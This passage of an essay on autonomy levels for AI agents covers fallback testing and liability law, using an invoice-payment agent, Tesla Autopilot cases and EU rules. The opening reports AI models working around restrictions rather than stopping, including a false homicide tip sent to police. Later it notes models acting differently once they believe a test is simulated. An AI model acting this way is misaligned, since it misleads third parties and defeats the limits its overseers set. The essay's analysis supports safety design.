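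Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, in which models, among other things, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and reached data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. In most of these cases, Claude cannot complete its task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company. This habit is especially bad in a T4 agent, because a restriction is often its signal to stop.

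One of these cases also shows how long detection can take. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented sighting through the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited submitting anything destructive but did not rule out submitting forms.

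Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police, who called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". No detective had acted on the tip because the police website had marked it as spam. The spam filter wasn't part of Anthropic's safety arrangements, so Anthropic could not take credit for that. If detectives had followed up the tip, deleting it in October would not have recovered the time they spent.

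A ban on "destructive" submissions leaves the model to judge what is destructive, whereas software could have enforced a ban on submitting any form. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This narrows the ODD to what Anthropic can detect, which is the right response when a detector has failed.

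### Tests that an agent could fail

A test of a safe state should create the trouble that the safe state is for. Hsu and colleagues suggest scenarios that include failures of tools, data and networks, requests outside the agent's domain, delayed handovers, and situations where the agent has to pause safely or recover. For the invoice agent, the tests might look like this:

| Test | What the company does | What counts as a failure |
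|---|---|---|
| Injected fault | Cuts the server's power at a random moment, including between a payment and its confirmation | A supplier receives two payments, or a payment is missing from the morning list |
| Out-of-domain request | Submits an invoice in Swiss francs, or an urgent email asking for a deposit today | The agent pays, or edits a record to make the invoice fit |
| Lost credentials | Withdraws the agent's access to the bank during a run | The agent looks for another way to pay |
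| Unreachable person | Lets every message go unanswered for a weekend | The agent treats silence as approval, or the safe state expires with nobody aware of it |
| Broken detector | Switches off the check on account numbers | Payments continue without the check |

The lost credentials test is the most important one for an agent that tends to work around restrictions. If the agent found an old password in a shared folder and used it to finish the run, it would get full marks on a test that counted only completed payments.

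Testers should also combine faults. The power cut that stops the server may also stop the email system, and then nobody would receive the message about the 59 unsent payments.

For each test, the company should record the time to safety, which Hsu and colleagues include among their measures. This time should run from the start of the fault until no further harm can happen, so it includes any time a payment spends waiting at the bank. The company should repeat every test many times, because the same model can stop in one run and carry on in the next.

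A system is easier to test repeatedly than a person. The clerk would need almost seven months of drills to support a claim of 90% reliability, but a computer can run thousands of simulated nights in far less time. If the agent reaches its safe state in all of 2,995 independent runs, we can claim with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 99.9%, because an agent with a success rate of exactly 99.9% would have just under a 5% chance (0.999²⁹⁹⁵) of succeeding in every run.

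That figure covers only the faults in the test. Anthropic's checks before release didn't reveal how serious the misbehaviour could be, partly because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. Running the old exercises thousands more times would not have helped.

Another weakness of simulated tests is that a model may act differently when it thinks nothing is real. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, two newer models still took harmful actions at concerning rates, but only after stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems. The wholesaler could run some of its tests on the live system, using one-euro invoices payable to a second account of its own. It could also rely more on parts whose behaviour doesn't depend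 on the model's beliefs, such as the bank, which will reject a withdrawn password.

### Is a tested agent safer than an unreliable person?

Hsu and colleagues claim that a tested T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent with an unreliable human fallback. This is plausible, and a rough calculation shows what it depends on.

Suppose the night clerk deals with 90% of failures in time, as in the 20 drills. The T4 agent reaches its safe state in 99% of the failures that its designers foresaw and in none of the others. The agent is therefore safer than the clerk only if its designers foresaw more than about 91% of failures. It would handle about 94% of all failures if they foresaw 95%, but only about 84% if they foresaw 85%.

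So the share of failures that nobody foresaw matters more than whether the agent handles the foreseen ones 99% or 99.9% of the time. The calculation slightly underestimates the agent, since cutting off its access to the bank will often work whatever the fault. It may also overestimate the clerk, who practised on foreseen failures and might do worse with an unforeseen one. It counts every failure equally, although the unforeseen ones could easily be the most expensive.

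The tiers also differ less than they appear to, because even a T3 agent needs a safe state while the clerk wakes up. A person on call is most useful when waiting causes harm and the person can do something about it in time. This is rarely true of a payment that the agent can hold until eight.

The claim therefore seems right for most of the invoice agent's night work, provided the tests include the crash and the lost credentials. Before cancelling the rota, the wholesaler could keep the clerk on call for a few months and record each failure and whether the tests had covered it. If the tests had missed three of the first ten failures, the clerk should stay on call.

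## Who bears the loss, and what may be claimed, at each level

Suppose the wholesaler keeps the clerk on call. The agent's vendor supplies the rule that compares each account number with the supplier file, but switches it off by mistake in an update. At 3 a.m. the agent pays €48,000 into a thief's account. The bank's fraud screening flags the payment and phones the clerk at 3.05. The bank can cancel the payment until 3.20, but the clerk doesn't answer until 3.40, and by then the money has gone.

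The clerk was the fallback, but that doesn't settle whether the wholesaler, the vendor or the bank bears the loss. J3016 describes who does what and has no rules on damages. A court applies its own tests, such as whether a product was defective or whether someone took reasonable care. The level may be evidence of what each party was supposed to do, but it has no other legal effect unless a statute or contract gives it one.

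### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can similarly protect a machine and its maker by taking the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude had to take over with confusing information. Much of the public discussion afterwards focused on the pilots' mistakes.

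The clerk is in a similar position. Their name is on the rota and the phone log shows a missed call, but someone would have to search through an update to find the vendor's mistake. Operators do sometimes neglect a job they could have done, so Elish's term shouldn't excuse them automatically. Blame depends on whether they had the time, information and access to prevent the harm. The clerk was asleep when the fifteen minutes began and didn't know that the vendor's check was off.

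### How a jury divided the blame at Level 2

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury had to decide how far a Level 2 driver's duties protect the maker. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on along a two-lane road in Key Largo. Autopilot's speed was limited to 45 mph there, but he had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV, and the crash killed her and seriously injured him.

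Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. Much of the evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) supports that. Both sides accepted that the operator of a Level 2 car is responsible for it, and that McGee could have avoided or mitigated the crash by doing his job. He admitted that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet and that he knew it was his job to react to a stop sign. Tesla also relied on SAE guidance that the driver alone should decide when to use a Level 2 feature.

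Judge Beth Bloom let the design defect claim go to a jury anyway. Florida courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a foreseeable way. They also use a second test, which asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and whether omitting it made the product unreasonably unsafe. Neither test depends on an SAE level. Bloom reasoned that McGee's admitted duty did not make him solely responsible, because an injury can have more than one legal cause.

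There was evidence for other causes. The owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian but did not sound an alert or brake. The system had also locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. He often regained access by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again.

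In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla owes compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

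The case against Tesla is weakest on causation. One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that nobody could know whether McGee would have used his phone at that junction without Autopilot, and drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign.

Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups support it in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that consumers did not expect a car to restrict where they used driver assistance, and that makers will drop useful safety features if each one creates a duty to add more. They have a point about automatic braking for objects outside the lane, which can make a car brake needlessly and get hit from behind. They are less convincing about restricting where drivers can use a feature, because the plaintiffs' experts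 testified that Cadillac's Super Cruise already did this.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, or about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

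The victims were bystanders, which made a great difference. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. According to Marquette University Law School, a driver who sued Tesla and was found 67% responsible would get nothing in most US states. The wholesaler is in the driver's position because it lost its own money. If similar rules applied and a court blamed the wholesaler for most of the loss because its clerk answered late, it might recover nothing from the vendor, however bad the update was.

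### What a maker may call its product

Tesla classifies its driver assistance as Level 2, but from May 2021 its website advertised a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla was in effect suggesting a much higher level to buyers than it declared to regulators.

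In December 2025 the California DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and violated state law. The judge said they followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV decided not to suspend the manufacturing licence, and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licences, as the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms.

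Tesla complied with the ruling but is contesting it. It sued on 13 February, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Tesla called the order "deeply flawed" and asked a Los Angeles court to vacate it. Drivers are separately trying to bring a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims and have asked the full Ninth Circuit appeals court to let it proceed, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

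The DMV's decision is about advertising and doesn't determine who pays for a crash, nor does it apply directly to AI agents. But ordinary rules against misleading advertising also cover software, so a vendor takes a similar risk if it sells an "autonomous" invoice agent but requires in the small print that a person review every payment.

### Driving laws that follow the role

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 attaches legal consequences to roles. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. The person in the driver's seat is then the "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives itself. They lose this protection if the vehicle signals them to take over and the time allowed for the handover runs out.

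The Act therefore separates people who must supervise from people who only have to respond to a request, which is roughly the boundary between SAE Levels 2 and 3. Autonomy levels for agents need the same boundary, because it would be unfair to judge a clerk who is only on call by what someone supervising the agent would have noticed.

Under a 2018 UK Act, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays the injured person quickly and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer (Interface, *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, 2025). Interface, a European think tank, wants to adapt this approach to AI agents. It concedes that there was little evidence of how well the UK rules work, because self-driving vehicles weren't yet in use on British roads when it wrote.

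Some carmakers have also accepted liability voluntarily. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, and Mercedes-Benz later took a similar position on Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. Such a promise applies only while the system is driving. A driver who ignores a request to take over may still be liable.

### Moving liability towards developers

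Interface proposes five levels for agents, based on how general an agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and what tools and environments it can reach. At low levels, liability would stay mostly with the user. As the agent's autonomy rises and the user loses control, more liability would move to the developers, who here include everyone who builds the model and the software around it. Developers would often be jointly liable, so an injured person wouldn't have to work out which of them caused the fault. At Level 5, courts might apply strict liability, under which a party pays for harm even if it took reasonable care.

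The principle that liability should follow control is sound, but the levels are an unreliable way to apply it. The invoice agent has one narrow task, which suggests a low level, but it decides by itself when and how to pay, which suggests a high one. Interface also places the start of the shift in liability at Levels 3 and 4 in its summary, but later leaves liability at Level 3 with the user. Either side in a dispute over €48,000 could therefore find support for its position.

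Assigning losses is also difficult because the company using an agent controls much of what happens. The wholesaler gave its agent access to the bank, set the payment limits and wrote the rota. Bahidika would divide responsibility among the developer, the deployer (here the wholesaler) and the user in proportion to their control. Responsibility for failures that nobody could have foreseen would usually fall to the deployer, which is best placed to insure against them.

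In Bahidika's examples, responsibility depends heavily on the setting, even though the agents might be at the same level. If a retailer's agent grants a refund it shouldn't have, the retailer is mainly responsible because it set the limits. If a personal assistant with access to someone's bank account sends money to the wrong recipient, the developer is mainly responsible because it shipped a product that could do so without explicit approval. The wholesaler's case resembles the retailer's, except that the developer's own update disabled the safeguard.

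Users can also choose risky settings. Interface recognises that someone who is not liable at Level 5 may deploy a very autonomous agent carelessly, so it would leave users with a duty to choose and oversee agents with care. British drivers can rely on a regulator's approval of a self-driving car, but agents have no such approval system, so their users have more to check.

The most serious problem is that a developer can escape liability by declaring a lower level. Suppose a developer sells an agent that works well unattended, and most customers buy it for that reason. The developer can add an approval button, state in the contract that the customer must review every payment, and call the agent a low-autonomy tool. Interface hopes that liability rules will encourage developers to build in control points such as user approval of financial transactions. But a button costs much less to build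 than a reliable safeguard, and most of the testers in Anthropic's coding study approved a dangerous command. A rule that reduced liability whenever a developer added a button would create more moral crumple zones.

Courts could prevent this by looking at foreseeable use instead of the declared level, as Florida's consumer test does. If a vendor advertises unattended use, prices the agent for it and can see in its logs that customers approve everything in seconds, it should have trouble blaming a customer for not reading payment 91. This is only a suggestion, and no court has yet adopted it as a rule for agents.

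### The law on agents in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and the organisations using them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Oversight must suit the system's "level of autonomy", but the Act doesn't define any levels.

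These rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, so a company with a high-risk agent needs to check which date applies. The wholesaler probably has no duty under these rules to keep anyone on call, because paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

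The new EU Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim under it if a defective agent injures them or destroys their private property or data. The wholesaler can't, because the directive covers only individuals and excludes purely financial losses. The Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, so the wholesaler's claim against the vendor rests on their contract and on national law.

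In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or that someone else was at fault, so under this rule the vendor and the wholesaler could still blame each other.

Transformer reported in December 2026 that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If passed, it might help a supplier or a stranger whom the agent harmed, but the wholesaler, as the customer, would probably not count as a third party.

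For now, contracts settle most of these questions. Bahidika complains that companies work out accountability for agents implicitly, through terms of service and ad hoc engineering decisions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms have capped each company's liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If the wholesaler pays its vendor €500 a month under a similar cap, it can recover at most €6,000 of its €48,000 loss, even if the vendor was entirely at fault. Large customers may be able to negotiate a higher cap. Interface notes that companies further down the chain often carry an unfair share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power.

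### One wrong payment under two kinds of level

The contract for the invoice agent could define an autonomy level by the agent's capability, for example "matches invoices as well as an experienced clerk", or by the fallback, for example "a person answers within fifteen minutes". The effects in this table are inferences from how companies usually write contracts and insurance policies. No statute gives either kind of level these effects.

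| | Capability-based level | Fallback-based level |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The vendor promises skill. Both sides can dispute who should have caught this payment | The vendor promises a working check and the wholesaler promises a clerk. Both have broken their promise |
| Insurance | The insurer can estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, but not whether anyone can stop them | The insurer can ask for drill results, and may reject the claim because the clerk took 35 minutes |
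| Advertising | "Expert-level" is hard to disprove | "No night staff needed" is false if the product relies on a clerk |
| Staffing | The wholesaler has to guess whether it needs a night clerk | The wholesaler knows that it needs one, and how quickly the clerk must answer |
| Incident report | "The agent paid the wrong account" | The check was off, the bank called at 3.05 and the clerk answered at 3.40 |

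The fallback-based level makes the facts much clearer but doesn't necessarily make the wholesaler better off. Under the capability-based level, the wholesaler had made no promise about a clerk and could argue that an expert agent should never have paid a new account. Under the fallback-based level, the wholesaler failed to perform a duty it had accepted in writing, so a well-advised vendor might prefer that level.

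The wholesaler should therefore insist that the same clause require the vendor to keep the account check running, test it after each update and tell customers about changes that affect their fallback. If a court then divided the loss equally, the vendor's share would be €24,000. But with the €6,000 cap, the wholesaler would still lose €42,000, so it should probably negotiate the cap before it argues about the autonomy level.

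The contract should also name the wholesaler, not the clerk, as the party that promises a fallback. Then if the clerk sleeps through a call, the wholesaler has failed to provide enough cover, perhaps because it put only one person on the rota. It already knew about that risk from its drills. If the contract named the clerk instead, one employee would be blamed for the wholesaler's staffing decision.

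Insurers may be the first to use fallback levels in practice. Policies against payment fraud often require a company to confirm changed bank details by phone before it pays, so they already set conditions on who checks what. An insurer could also offer a lower premium to a company that has tested its fallback. But it could use the level to reject claims too, so the wholesaler needs to know whether one late answer voids its cover.

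US regulators already require carmakers to report certain crashes, with different thresholds for Level 2 systems and for Levels 3 to 5. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk systems, so the wholesaler probably doesn't have to report its loss under the Act. It should tell the vendor anyway, and the vendor should warn its other customers that night, because the same update may have switched off their checks too.

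### Who should declare the level, and who should check it

Declaring the level takes both the vendor and the wholesaler, because the vendor doesn't know the wholesaler's staff rota and the wholesaler couldn't have known that an update would disable a check. The vendor should declare the fallback its product needs, and the wholesaler should declare the level at which it runs the product. If the product needs a person to respond within fifteen minutes and the wholesaler has nobody on duty at night, both can then see the mismatch before any money moves.

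The vendor and the wholesaler both have reasons to misdeclare the level. The vendor gains from a high level in its advertising and a low one in its contract. The wholesaler might declare that the agent needs nobody, to save on night staff, or that a person approves everything, to reassure its auditors. One defence is to require a single declaration for all purposes, so that the brochure, the contract and the insurance application all give the same level. Under such a rule, Tesla could not have advertised trips without a driver's involvement while classing the same system as Level 2.

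Hsu and colleagues require a named person, the agent's accountable owner, to sign for the agent's level, even in an Asserted Profile. Outsiders still have to trust the company unless the Profile is Verified, in which case an independent assessor also signs a report. The Profile records who is responsible for the model, the software around it and the infrastructure, so a buyer can see whether the vendor takes responsibility for its own updates.

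A small wholesaler can't afford to hire an independent assessor every month. A self-declared level with drill records is probably enough for an agent that pays known suppliers up to a modest limit. An agent that moves other people's money should have an outside check, because those people didn't choose the arrangement and can't inspect it. The assessor shouldn't depend on the vendor for future work, and should publish enough for customers to see which failures the tests covered.

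Courts and regulators can correct false declarations, but slowly. The California DMV took more than four years to rule on Tesla's advertising, and the Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash. An agent's vendor may replace the model several times in one year, so the agent will probably no longer be in use by the time a court rules on its declared level.
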